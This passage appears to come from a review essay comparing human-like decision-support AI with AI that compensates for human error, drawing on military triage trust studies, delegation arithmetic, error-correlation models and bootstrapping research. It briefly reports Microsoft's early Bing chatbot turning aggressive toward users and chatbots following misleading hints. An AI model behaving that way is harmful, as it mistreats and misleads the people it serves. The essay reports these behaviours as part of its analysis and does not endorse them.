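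*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI start-up Conjecture, made a related proposal for safety reasons. Conjecture wanted to build "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people could know in advance, as a step towards making much more powerful AI safe. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes the goal as a system that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a system would have to do more than the chess program Maia, which only predicts human moves. Unlike the systems Keswani and colleagues want, it would need to reason like a human but not like any particular user.

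Conjecture withheld most technical details because it believed its competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, so outside researchers had little to test. One commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the plan in *Cognitive Emulation* was disconnected from other safety work and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another praised the company for trying something so different. In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called "Cognitive Software".

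### Matching an AI to a medic

In the Moment, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, has produced the most direct experimental evidence on whether people trust AI that decides as they do. According to CSIAC, a US defence information centre, the programme aims to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers where there is no agreed right answer. Its first phase covered battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's goal as AI that can take on "human-off-the-loop" decisions. Such AI would make decisions on people's behalf rather than help them decide.

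In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) first had to measure how a medic tends to decide. They focused on two attributes: how strongly a medic prioritises saving as many lives as possible, and how strongly they favour patients likely to function well after treatment. Medics worked through scenarios that forced a choice on one attribute at a time, such as whether to treat several moderately injured soldiers or one who was close to death.

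Few medics choose the same way every time, so Cohn and colleagues represented each one by a curve instead of a single score. The curve shows how often the medic's choices expressed each level of the attribute. They then compared the medic's curve, P, with the AI's curve, Q, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

D(P ‖ M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/M(x)]

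M is the average of the two curves, and D measures how far each curve departs from it. The result is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. As a simplified example, if a medic chooses to save more people in 80% of scenarios and an AI does so in 20%, the divergence is about 0.28. If the AI also does so in 80%, the divergence is 0, even if the two chose differently in some scenarios. A low divergence therefore shows that the medic and the AI have similar overall tendencies, but not that they would agree about a particular patient.

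Other researchers in the programme built AI systems to fit these profiles. One system used a language model, with prompts and example cases to make it favour a high or low level of an attribute. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios for this purpose, in which each answer is labelled as showing, for example, high or low risk aversion. Another system searched past triage decisions for ones that fitted both the patient and the profile. Participants then saw the choices of anonymous decision-makers, without knowing whether they were human, and rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it.

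In a trial run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match did not reliably predict trust on either attribute. Cohn and colleagues then shortened the scenarios and added an injury score for each patient. In the next study, a closer match predicted both trust and delegation for the number of lives saved, but not for patients' later functioning. A link appeared for both attributes only after the researchers recalculated the scores with a new method, which they developed in response to that disappointing result. A new group of participants would provide a better test of the method.

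McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report clearer results from 64 military medical staff. They measured how much each person prioritised patients who were not to blame for the incident, patients from their own unit, and their own safety, and whether they would leave current patients to search for more. Participants then judged AI systems that researchers had matched to them, mismatched or left at their default settings. The correlation between match and trust was about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Its effect on delegation looked much larger. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the default one, they chose the matched one 85% of the time, though this doesn't show how many would have kept the decision for themselves.

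Keswani and colleagues report that Summerville and colleagues (2025) found that both military triage experts and people recruited online trusted an AI more, and delegated more to it, when they thought it made medical decisions as they would. Smith and colleagues showed 263 civilians an AI that made either the same choice as they had in a similar scenario or the opposite one. Making the same choice multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when the AI agreed with the participant, but their analysis does not support this, because neither relevant effect was statistically significant and the larger one was in the opposite direction.

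Keswani and colleagues cite the triage research as evidence for cognitive alignment, but most of it tested something narrower. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' studies saw only the AI's decisions, so an AI that reached the same decisions in a completely different way would have earned the same trust. The results show that people prefer an AI that shares their priorities, but not whether they would trust it still more if it also shared their reasoning. That is the question that matters for the doctor with the kidney, because the two systems she can choose from make similar decisions.

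An AI may not have to match its user closely on everything. Borders and colleagues (2025), whose work Keswani and colleagues also describe, found that medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership often would not delegate to colleagues who put their own group first. Similarly, a kidney AI might be allowed to weigh waiting time a little differently from the doctor, but never to consider a patient's ethnicity.

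### Preference, accuracy and shared mistakes

None of these studies shows that patients would do better. The triage researchers chose decisions without a right answer, so they measured trust and delegation rather than the quality of the decisions. McVay and de Visser (2025) themselves say in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems* that it is essential to test whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted.

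The survey has a similar gap, because it stipulated equal accuracy. For the kidney ranking, Keswani and colleagues defined accuracy as how well the AI's decisions matched those the participant would make with enough time and information. By that definition, no AI can be more accurate than the participant's own considered judgement. Yet a doctor might well accept unfamiliar reasoning from an AI that was much better than her at predicting which transplants would succeed.

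Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, and that a much more accurate AI could be worth choosing for that reason alone. But they see no principled reason why cognitive alignment must reduce accuracy, and they cite early work by Cousins and colleagues in which it did not always do so. They also think alignment could raise accuracy, because people's explanations of their choices give a model more to learn from than the choices alone.

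The strength of this case depends on which part of the decision the AI is making. Allocating a kidney involves a forecast of how long each patient would live with it and a judgement about whose claim is stronger. For the judgement, there may be no better standard than what the doctor would conclude on reflection, and a model of her reasoning is a sensible way to predict that. The forecast, however, can turn out to be wrong, and an AI limited to the factors and steps a doctor would use cannot exploit a pattern that no doctor has noticed. A hospital could let the AI make forecasts by whatever method works best and then apply the doctor's own rule to them, as long as the AI's report clearly separated the forecasts from the judgement.

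*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives formal support for weighing three things separately when deciding whether to delegate to an AI: how well its values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are and what actions are open to it. Delegating every kind of decision requires a nearly perfect match of values. But for a particular kind of decision, delegating can be the best choice despite a significant mismatch, if the AI is accurate enough or can do things the user cannot.

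A close match can also do harm when the user is wrong. Suppose the doctor underestimates how well older patients do after a transplant, even after careful thought. An AI that reasoned as she does would repeat the mistake, and she might take its agreement as confirmation. Advice can improve a decision only when it differs from what the user would have decided alone, and the triage studies suggest that people trust an AI less when it does. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI which serves human goals will often have to estimate how much its users overtrust it and counter that overtrust. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) adds that explanations fitted to a user's own criteria can steer decisions, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible.

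Keswani and colleagues have a partial answer. Their proposed system would show the doctor patterns in her choices and let her mark the ones she wants the AI to avoid. This could catch a bias she rejects once she sees it, but not a false belief she sincerely holds. They want researchers to be able to build cognitively aligned AI for people who will accept nothing else, but they do not claim that it is always best in high-stakes situations or that wanting it is enough to justify using it.

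But the patients have not chosen the medic whose reasoning the AI would follow. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised systems could amplify individual biases, for example by giving severely disabled patients lower priority when a medic cares strongly about later functioning. Two patients with the same needs could also receive different treatment because different medics were on duty. Cohn and colleagues would therefore allow an AI to follow its user only within limits set by medical doctrine and ethics.

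## The case for AI that differs from people

A doctor who underestimates how well older patients do after a transplant would benefit from an aid that disagrees with her. Some critics of human-like AI therefore want machines that make up for human weaknesses instead of sharing them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects instead that machines that act like people obscure who is responsible for what they do. It also isn't obvious why the doctor should have the last word if a machine is more accurate than she is.

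### Making up for noise and bias

*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* is a single-author preprint that responds to Gonzalez and Heidari. Its author says they assume that AI must mirror human thinking, including its limits, to complement it. But human judgement is noisy (it varies at random) and biased (it errs consistently in one direction), and the author wants AI to compensate for both.

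An AI can remove noise while keeping bias. Suppose a doctor estimates how many years each patient will live after a transplant. Her guesses are two years too low on average (the bias), and her errors have a standard deviation of three years (the noise). The mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy for which lower is better, is the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation. Hers is 2² + 3² = 13.

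She could work with an AI that copies her judgement without the random variation. Or she could work with an unrelated AI that guesses one year too high on average, with a standard deviation of two years and random errors independent of hers.

| Who estimates | Average error (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | −2 | 3 | 13 |
| Copy of the doctor | −2 | 0 | 4 |
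| Average of doctor and copy | −2 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| Unrelated AI | +1 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of doctor and unrelated AI | −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Working alone, the copy beats both the doctor and the unrelated AI. But no weighted average of the doctor and her copy can score better than 4, because both are two years too low. The unrelated AI is the better partner even though it is less accurate than the copy. (This depends on its bias as well as its design. If it also guessed two years too low, averaging it with the doctor would give 7.25.)

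The objection is only partly fair to Gonzalez's own design. She leaves the advice to an optimal algorithm and uses the cognitive model only to anticipate the user's mistakes. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* also calls for AI that extends human cognition. The objection is stronger against an AI that uses the cognitive model to make its own decisions, such as one that reasons as its user would.

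The preprint's two complaints are also in tension. Its author says that AI trained on human behaviour picks up human-like properties. If so, it may pick up human biases too, and replacing a cognitive model with a data-driven one would not automatically help correct the doctor's biases.

The author proposes that designers give people and AI the roles that suit them, make the AI's uncertainty clear, and adapt it to each user only in ways that improve decisions. The author also proposes that the person and the AI model whatever features of each other matter for the task, without the AI having to copy how the person thinks. Here the author concedes much of what Gonzalez wants. The remaining dispute is whether a model of the user should work through steps like those of human memory, which the author would settle by how well the team performs.

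*Advice from artificial intelligence*, a research review, describes one way to adapt an aid without a theory of memory. Designers can adjust how readily it raises an alarm to suit the user's strengths and weaknesses. For a radiologist who rarely raises false alarms but often misses small tumours, they could make the aid flag more doubtful spots. They could do this from a record of her errors, without knowing why she makes them. The review also reports that people used an AI's advice more when its expertise complemented their own, although they did not always trust it more. Researchers who rely heavily on trust ratings, as the military triage researchers did, could therefore undervalue an adviser that differs from its user.

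### Trusting performance instead of likeness

*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) rejects human intelligence as the standard for AI. Psychologists have described more than 200 cognitive biases, and Korteling and colleagues doubt that training can do much to reduce them, because many come from the way the brain processes signals. For instance, nerve cells exaggerate contrasts, which helps people see and move, but a similar exaggeration can distort how they weigh evidence. Korteling and colleagues expect a team of people and AI to be better and safer if the AI lacks these biases, even if people need extra training to work with it.

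They also thought that human-like partners would be very hard to build and would add little to what people can already do. The first claim has held up poorly, since in 2021 they expected AI to keep struggling with human language for the near future, and language models now handle it fluently. The second has held up better, at least for some tasks. Even *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, which calls for better tests of how human-like AI is, acknowledges that weather forecasting does not need a human-like system.

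Korteling and colleagues disagree with supporters of cognitive alignment about trust. People trust aeroplanes and mobile phones without understanding them, and Korteling and colleagues want trust in AI to rest mainly on tested performance too. They consider human explanations a poor model for AI, because people cannot observe how their own thoughts arise and often invent reasons afterwards, and they ask whether "a real black box" might be more trustworthy than "a confabulating one".

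The comparison with aeroplanes suits a passenger better than a doctor. A passenger decides only whether to board, and the airline's safety record is enough for that. A doctor with the final say must judge whether the AI is right about a particular patient. Even if she knows it is right 95% of the time, she doesn't know whether this patient is among the 5% it gets wrong.

A model can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes shortcut learning, in which a model bases its diagnosis on an irrelevant cue. For example, a model might learn to recognise the portable scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would score well there but fail in a hospital that used the scanner for everyone. Good performance therefore justifies trust only if the hospital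 tests the AI on patients like its own. An accurate explanation could help by exposing the shortcut before it harmed anyone.

### Tools instead of teammates

Shneiderman, an emeritus professor at the University of Maryland, wants designers to stop describing AI as a teammate. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes his plea for "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices". The review links the teammate idea to unclear responsibility and to users who reject the machine's advice too readily or stop checking it. A tool should behave predictably and leave its user in control. Shneiderman also thinks that modelling AI on people limits designers' ambition, since computers can help people do things that no human assistant could.

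*Why Do A.I. Chatbots Use 'I'?* (Hill, 2025), in *The New York Times*, quotes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who calls it "a deceit" for chatbots to talk as if they had favourite things and were curious about their users. In 2023, when ChatGPT apologised for being unable to help with a request, he suggested that it should instead say that OpenAI had designed it not to respond to such requests, so that the user would know which company had made that choice. Brookings, an American think tank, similarly argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility less clear than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it.

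A human-like aid in a hospital might give a doctor the message "I'm worried about this patient's kidneys." A tool of the kind Shneiderman wants might display a 30% risk of kidney failure within two days, with the names of the model and its supplier. The second message gives the doctor more to check and leaves out only the expression of worry, which the aid doesn't feel.

Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told Hill that such systems have learned from a vast amount of writing by and about humans, so they have a better model of being human than of being a tool. She also sees a risk in making Claude more tool-like, because tools have no judgement and may not object to a bad idea.

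Her argument is stronger for general chatbots than for specialised decision aids. Software can warn doctors about dangerous prescriptions without having a personality, because its designers knew in advance which ones to look for. Conversation becomes more useful when nobody could have written the warning in advance, or when the doctor wants to dispute it. Even then, the aid can respond to the doctor without claiming to have feelings.

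AI as Normal Technology's *People keep anthropomorphizing AI. Here's why* also defends thinking of a chatbot as a person, because doing so can help users predict its behaviour. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot sometimes turned aggressive, and users could avoid this by steering clear of topics that would provoke a moody person. But the article also says the habit can do harm as well as good.

Many supporters of AI "teammates" deny that the word means anything human-like. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), many people see AI as a tool, though they are not the majority, and some researchers would call a machine a teammate even if it did not perform as a human does. Gonzalez and colleagues also say that their use of the term does not imply human-like agency. For decisions that are safety-critical or depend on values, they want AI to be an adviser with little independence,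 which is close to Shneiderman's position. He could also accept a cognitive model inside the machine, as long as the machine did not pose as a person.

Shneiderman's point about responsibility holds whether or not a human-like manner misleads people. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer may vary between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a human-like design made a chatbot seem more human but did not change how competent or intelligent users thought it was.

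He expects human-like machines to disappear, as did Tillie the All-Time Teller, a 1970s cash machine with a portrait of a blonde woman on the front. But people use chatbots by talking to them, which they have little reason to do with a cash machine. Companies can also make money by keeping users attached to chatbots. Lionel Robert, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Hill that dependence is a problem for users but "good for business".

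### Letting the more accurate party decide

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice from 2018: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." They disagree with him, but simple arithmetic supports his view whenever the algorithm is much more accurate than the person. To improve on an AI, someone who can overrule it has to correct more errors than they introduce. In a two-answer task, with *a* again standing for the AI's accuracy, *o* for the overreliance rate and *u* for the underreliance rate, this requires:

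(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) > *a* × *u*

The radiologist in the earlier example accepts 70% of the AI's wrong answers and rejects 5% of its right ones. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, she raised accuracy to 82%. If the AI is right 99% of the time and her habits stay the same, she corrects three errors in every 1,000 scans and introduces about 50, so accuracy falls to about 94%. To break even, she could reject no more than one right answer in 330.

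As she learned how good the AI was, she might overrule it less often, but then she would probably catch fewer of its errors too. Eventually she would approve whatever it recommended.

Gonzalez accepts part of this argument. In her interview with Bittel, she said that some decisions "may be fully automated" because they are routine and well defined. The arithmetic is less persuasive for other decisions, partly because it treats all errors as equally harmful. The radiologist's review is still worthwhile if each error she catches would have done at least 17 times as much harm as each one she introduces.

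A doctor is most likely to catch such errors in unusual cases. Korteling and colleagues think that people still respond better to unexpected situations, and that people should keep enough skill to take over if a machine fails. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI cannot question whether its data are valid. A doctor at the bedside may notice that the test results belong to another patient, while an AI that has only the record would give a confident answer about the wrong person. This supports letting the doctor overrule the AI when she has information the AI lacks, but not whenever she disagrees with it. A hospital could also have staff check the data and leave the diagnosis to the AI.

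Gonzalez and colleagues also object that an AI cannot be held responsible, so people should sign off on consequential decisions. Someone has to answer for any harm, but that could be the hospital that chose and tested the system rather than a doctor who reviews every case. A doctor who signs off on decisions she has no realistic chance of improving takes the blame for them without having any control.

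The argument for delegation is weakest where people disagree about values. When two patients need the same kidney, there may be no right answer against which to measure an AI's accuracy. Even in cancer screening, people have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed tumour. Until they do, it may be unclear which of two systems performs better. Once they have decided, an AI could apply their decision to every scan.

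### Theories, data and the Riemann hypothesis

Felin and Holweg oppose replacing people for a more basic reason. They think people form theories, while AI extrapolates from past data. They argue that new knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the evidence or even contradicts it, because people use theories to decide what evidence to look for and which experiments to try. This differs from the usual account of rationality, in which the strength of a belief should match the evidence for it.

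Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. Lord Kelvin and other leading scientists agreed. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. In 1903, after another public failure, *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after that failure. According to Felin and Holweg, anyone who had simply followed the evidence would have bet against the brothers.

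In medicine, the equivalent might be a doctor who suspects a cause that nothing in the patient's record supports, and orders the test that reveals it. But Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of the Wright brothers "opportunistically", and that people often cling to wrong beliefs. Their example does not help a hospital tell in advance which doctor's hunch deserves a test.

Recent work in mathematics also counts against their claim that AI is "largely backward-looking and imitative". In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Claude did not prove it, but raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying the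 work showed that AI could do "interesting mathematical research" as well as solve the problems people give it.

A full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge supplied some of the direction, but a system that could only imitate earlier work could hardly have done the rest.

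A narrower version of Felin and Holweg's argument still holds. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it did not require going against the evidence the way the Wright brothers had. Claude could also work on it without physical tests, whereas testing a doctor's theory may require a biopsy, and someone has to decide whether the patient should bear the risk.

The proof is even weaker evidence that hospitals can delegate their decisions. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, whoever found it, but nothing comparable can confirm a diagnosis before treatment begins. When Claude solved the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem, in July 2026, the mathematician Akhil Mathew told Fortune (2026) that people could check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Mathew wanted the story for the insight it would give, but a doctor may need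 one to work out whether the answer is right.

### How the views compare

The views ask different things of each kind of human-likeness:

| View | Process | Prediction | Explanation | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive AI | Model the user's memory and choices, alongside an optimal algorithm | Essential for anticipating errors | Can adapt to the user's thinking | Not required |
| Cognitive alignment | Reason as the user does or would endorse | Match the user's considered judgement | Familiar and faithful | Not required |
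| Compensation | Use whatever improves the team's decisions | Useful for correcting errors | State uncertainty; tested performance matters more than reasons | A poor basis for trust |
| Tools | Use anything predictable that the user can control | Not at issue | Make clear who is responsible | Avoid it |
| Delegation | Use whatever is most accurate | Unnecessary if nobody overrules the AI | Not needed to make the decision | Irrelevant |

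## Whether human-like systems repeat human errors

People who want AI to make up for human weaknesses expect human-like AI to miss what people miss. The cost of this depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each get 20% of scans wrong. Let φ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both get exactly the same scans wrong. The share of scans that both get wrong is then:

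0.2 × 0.2 + φ × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16φ

The 0.04 is the overlap that chance alone would produce. (For error rates *e* and *f*, the general formula is *ef* + φ√(*e*(1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *f*)).)

| φ | Both wrong | Radiologist right when the AI is wrong | Best possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The last column assumes that someone settles every disagreement correctly. If each scan has only two possible answers, either the radiologist or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. With independent errors, both are right on 64% of scans and they disagree on 32%. If the radiologist settles a share *r* of the disagreements correctly, joint accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32*r*. When φ is 0.5, it is 0.72 + 0.16*r*. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 80% in both cases, the same as either alone. A more independent AI therefore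 gives higher joint accuracy only if the radiologist settles more than half of the disagreements correctly.

An AI whose errors are more like hers can still be the better aid if it is also more accurate. Suppose an AI gets 5% of scans wrong, all of them among the 20% she gets wrong. Its errors are as strongly correlated with hers as its accuracy allows (φ is about 0.46), and she can never correct it, but it is right 95% of the time without her help. With the independent AI, she would have to settle 31 of every 32 disagreements correctly to reach 95%.

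### When a pair beats both of its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a person and an AI together outperform both. They start with the case in which the final decision always follows the two when they agree. The pair then needs to meet two conditions:

- When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not. This is the earlier break-even condition for overruling an AI.
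- When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not.

Sometimes a doctor reconsiders and rejects an answer that she and the AI shared. To account for this, let *L* be the share of cases in which the pair abandons a shared right answer, minus the share in which it abandons a shared wrong one. The two conditions are met if the share of all cases in which siding with the doctor was right, minus the share in which it was wrong, is greater than *L*, and the same is true of siding with the AI.

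These conditions follow from counting right and wrong answers, so no experiment could refute them, but experiments can show how often real clinicians meet them. Campagner and colleagues examined seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts can also be used to calculate φ and the best possible accuracy.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | φ | Best possible |
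|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.04 | 95% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.35 | 80% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.16 | 93% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.37 | 90% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 0.01 | 95% |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 0.13 | 95% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 0.36 | 87% |

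The pair beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only the last three datasets. Those were also the only datasets in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI, although the margin was tiny for the spinal X-rays. Error correlation does not explain why the pair succeeded in some datasets and not others, because φ was almost zero for the knee scans, where it failed, and 0.36 for the colorectal lesions, where it succeeded. In every dataset, the pair fell between 7 and 17 points short of what it could have achieved.

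Across the four failures, clinicians lost far more by ignoring the AI's good advice than by following its bad advice. When they were wrong at first and saw the AI's right answer, they kept their own in 59% to 84% of cases. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in only 9% to 15%. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest a different explanation.

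The values of φ call for some caution because five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes probably reflect the study's design rather than how a real system fails. The two real systems, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, had very different correlations, and the X-ray study recorded only 288 decisions.

A hospital also can't check these conditions while making a decision, because checking them requires knowing the right answer. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* makes this point, and adds that two very poor decision-makers can achieve complementarity by being less bad together than either is alone, and that a small gain may not justify the extra time and effort the pair needs.

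### When similarity hurts and when it helps

An earlier model treats the person and the AI as two noisy signals that a program combines. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition networks identify objects in distorted photographs. They estimated the correlation between the underlying confidence signals rather than directly comparing right and wrong answers. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

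This meant that combining a person with a less accurate network could work better than combining two people. The networks are long out of date, so the figures say little about current AI, but the model behind them is still useful. Let *h* and *m* be the strengths of the human and machine signals, measured against the same amount of noise, and let ρ be their correlation. The strength of the combined signal, *s*, is:

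*s*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)

If the two signals are equally strong, more correlation always makes the combination worse. If one is much weaker, a high correlation can help. With *h* = 1 and *m* = 0.3, *s*² is 1.09 when ρ is 0, falls to 1.00 when ρ is 0.3, and rises to 1.69 when ρ is 0.8. When the correlation is high, the weak signal contains mostly the same noise as the strong one, so a program can use it to estimate that noise and subtract it. The program must know the correlation to do this, and a doctor comparing two diagnoses could hardly do the same in her head.

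Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible. They point out that this conflicts with the aim of building models that mimic how people think. The conflict applies only to the part of a decision aid that gives advice, because a perfect copy of the user would add nothing to the user's own judgement. It does not apply to a separate model like Gonzalez's, which is meant to predict the user and would ideally be a perfect copy.

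### Why a copy can beat the expert

The strongest evidence for imitation comes from a technique called judgemental bootstrapping. A researcher asks an expert to judge many cases, then fits a simple formula to those judgements without using the right answers. The formula is usually a weighted sum of the facts the expert had. The researcher then uses the formula in place of the expert to judge new cases.

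In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg built formulas of this kind for clinicians making a diagnosis. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, even when he fitted a formula to a small set of cases and tested it on new ones. In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), Dawes reported that a formula imitating a university admissions committee made better predictions than the committee did. These formulas are human-like in their predictions but not in how they reach them.

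To see why a copy can win, split the expert's judgement into the formula's output and a remainder. Let *R* be the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula's output, and measure accuracy as correlation with the truth. Then:

expert's accuracy = *R* × formula's accuracy + √(1 − *R*²) × remainder's accuracy

If the remainder is pure inconsistency, its accuracy is zero. With *R* = 0.8 and a formula whose accuracy is 0.5, the expert's accuracy is then only 0.4. But the remainder may contain insight, for example if the doctor notices that a patient looks much sicker than the test results suggest. With *R* = 0.8, the expert is more accurate than the formula if the remainder is more than a third as accurate as the formula.

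Like the copy of the doctor in the earlier transplant example, the formula removes noise but keeps bias, because it learns any mistake the expert makes consistently. Measuring accuracy by correlation can hide this bias, because survival estimates that are all two years too low correlate with the truth as well as they would without the error.

Suppose the radiologist's 20 errors in 100 scans consist of 12 random lapses and 8 mistakes that she makes whenever she sees a certain kind of shadow. An AI that copied her judgement without the lapses would get 92 scans right instead of 80. But it would make the same 8 mistakes, so the two together could get at most 92 right. An AI whose 20 errors were independent of hers could in principle raise her score to 96, although she would have to settle seven of every eight disagreements correctly just to reach 92.

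Other research suggests that the expert contributes less to a formula's success than it first appears. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that weighted sums with random weights also beat human judges. He suggested that this may be because it is enough that each weight has the right sign. If so, much of the benefit comes from applying any sensible formula consistently. The expert would mainly be needed to say which facts matter and whether each is favourable or unfavourable, and a detailed model of her reasoning would add little.

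Copying an expert is most useful when nobody has recorded how past cases turned out. If a hospital has those records, it can instead fit a formula to the outcomes, which can correct bias as well as noise. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which formulas fitted to outcomes predicted better than trained people's intuition.

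### Whether language models go wrong where people do

Language models learn from the writing of many people, so they may average out individual lapses while keeping the mistakes that many people share, much as a bootstrapping formula does. They can also be suggestible, like people. In the tests by Afolabi and colleagues, chatbots followed misleading hints.

A system can share a human bias and still make mistakes on different cases. A doctor and a language model might both favour the first diagnosis they are given, yet misdiagnose different patients because they start from different notes. An unbiased model could also misdiagnose the same patients as the doctor because those patients have unusual symptoms. Researchers therefore have to compare errors case by case.

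*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) measured the correlation between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have since replaced. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments and 0.96 for questions about future events from a test called ForecastBench.

When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, however they reached their forecast. Some of the correlation in that second figure therefore comes from how unpredictable the events were, so it does not show that the models reason almost exactly like people.

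Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of their 12 combinations of instructions and tasks turned a positive correlation between the models' and people's errors negative. This was contrarian reasoning in the social science task, which changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. It also made the model's own predictions less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.029 to 0.035. But combining those predictions with people's reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of people's predictions alone, whereas combining the model's ordinary predictions with people's reduced it by about 3%.

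Their mathematical results explain why negative correlation is so valuable to someone who doesn't know how good an AI is. If a doctor knew exactly how the AI's estimates related to her own and to the truth, she could benefit from almost any new information in them. Suppose instead that she knows only a minimum, δ, for how strongly the AI's estimates vary with the truth, and a maximum, γ, for how strongly its errors vary with hers. If *v* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is error, she can be sure of benefiting only when:

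γ < δ × *v*

If a fifth of the variation in her estimates is error, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. The more accurate she is, the smaller the shared error must be. If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, γ is zero or below, and giving the AI a small weight is certain to help.

A broader comparison, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), also found a lot of overlap between human and AI errors. GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people answered questions that tested knowledge, the reading of long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI alone scored 68.9%, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored about 78%. A program that chose between them based on their confidence scored 69.3%, partly because the AI was about as confident when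 wrong as when right. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's errors.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), by Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, compared neuroscientists with three versions of Llama 2, a model family that is now well out of date. Both had to say which of two summaries gave a study's real results. The models tended to agree with one another about which items were hard, but agreed less with the neuroscientists.

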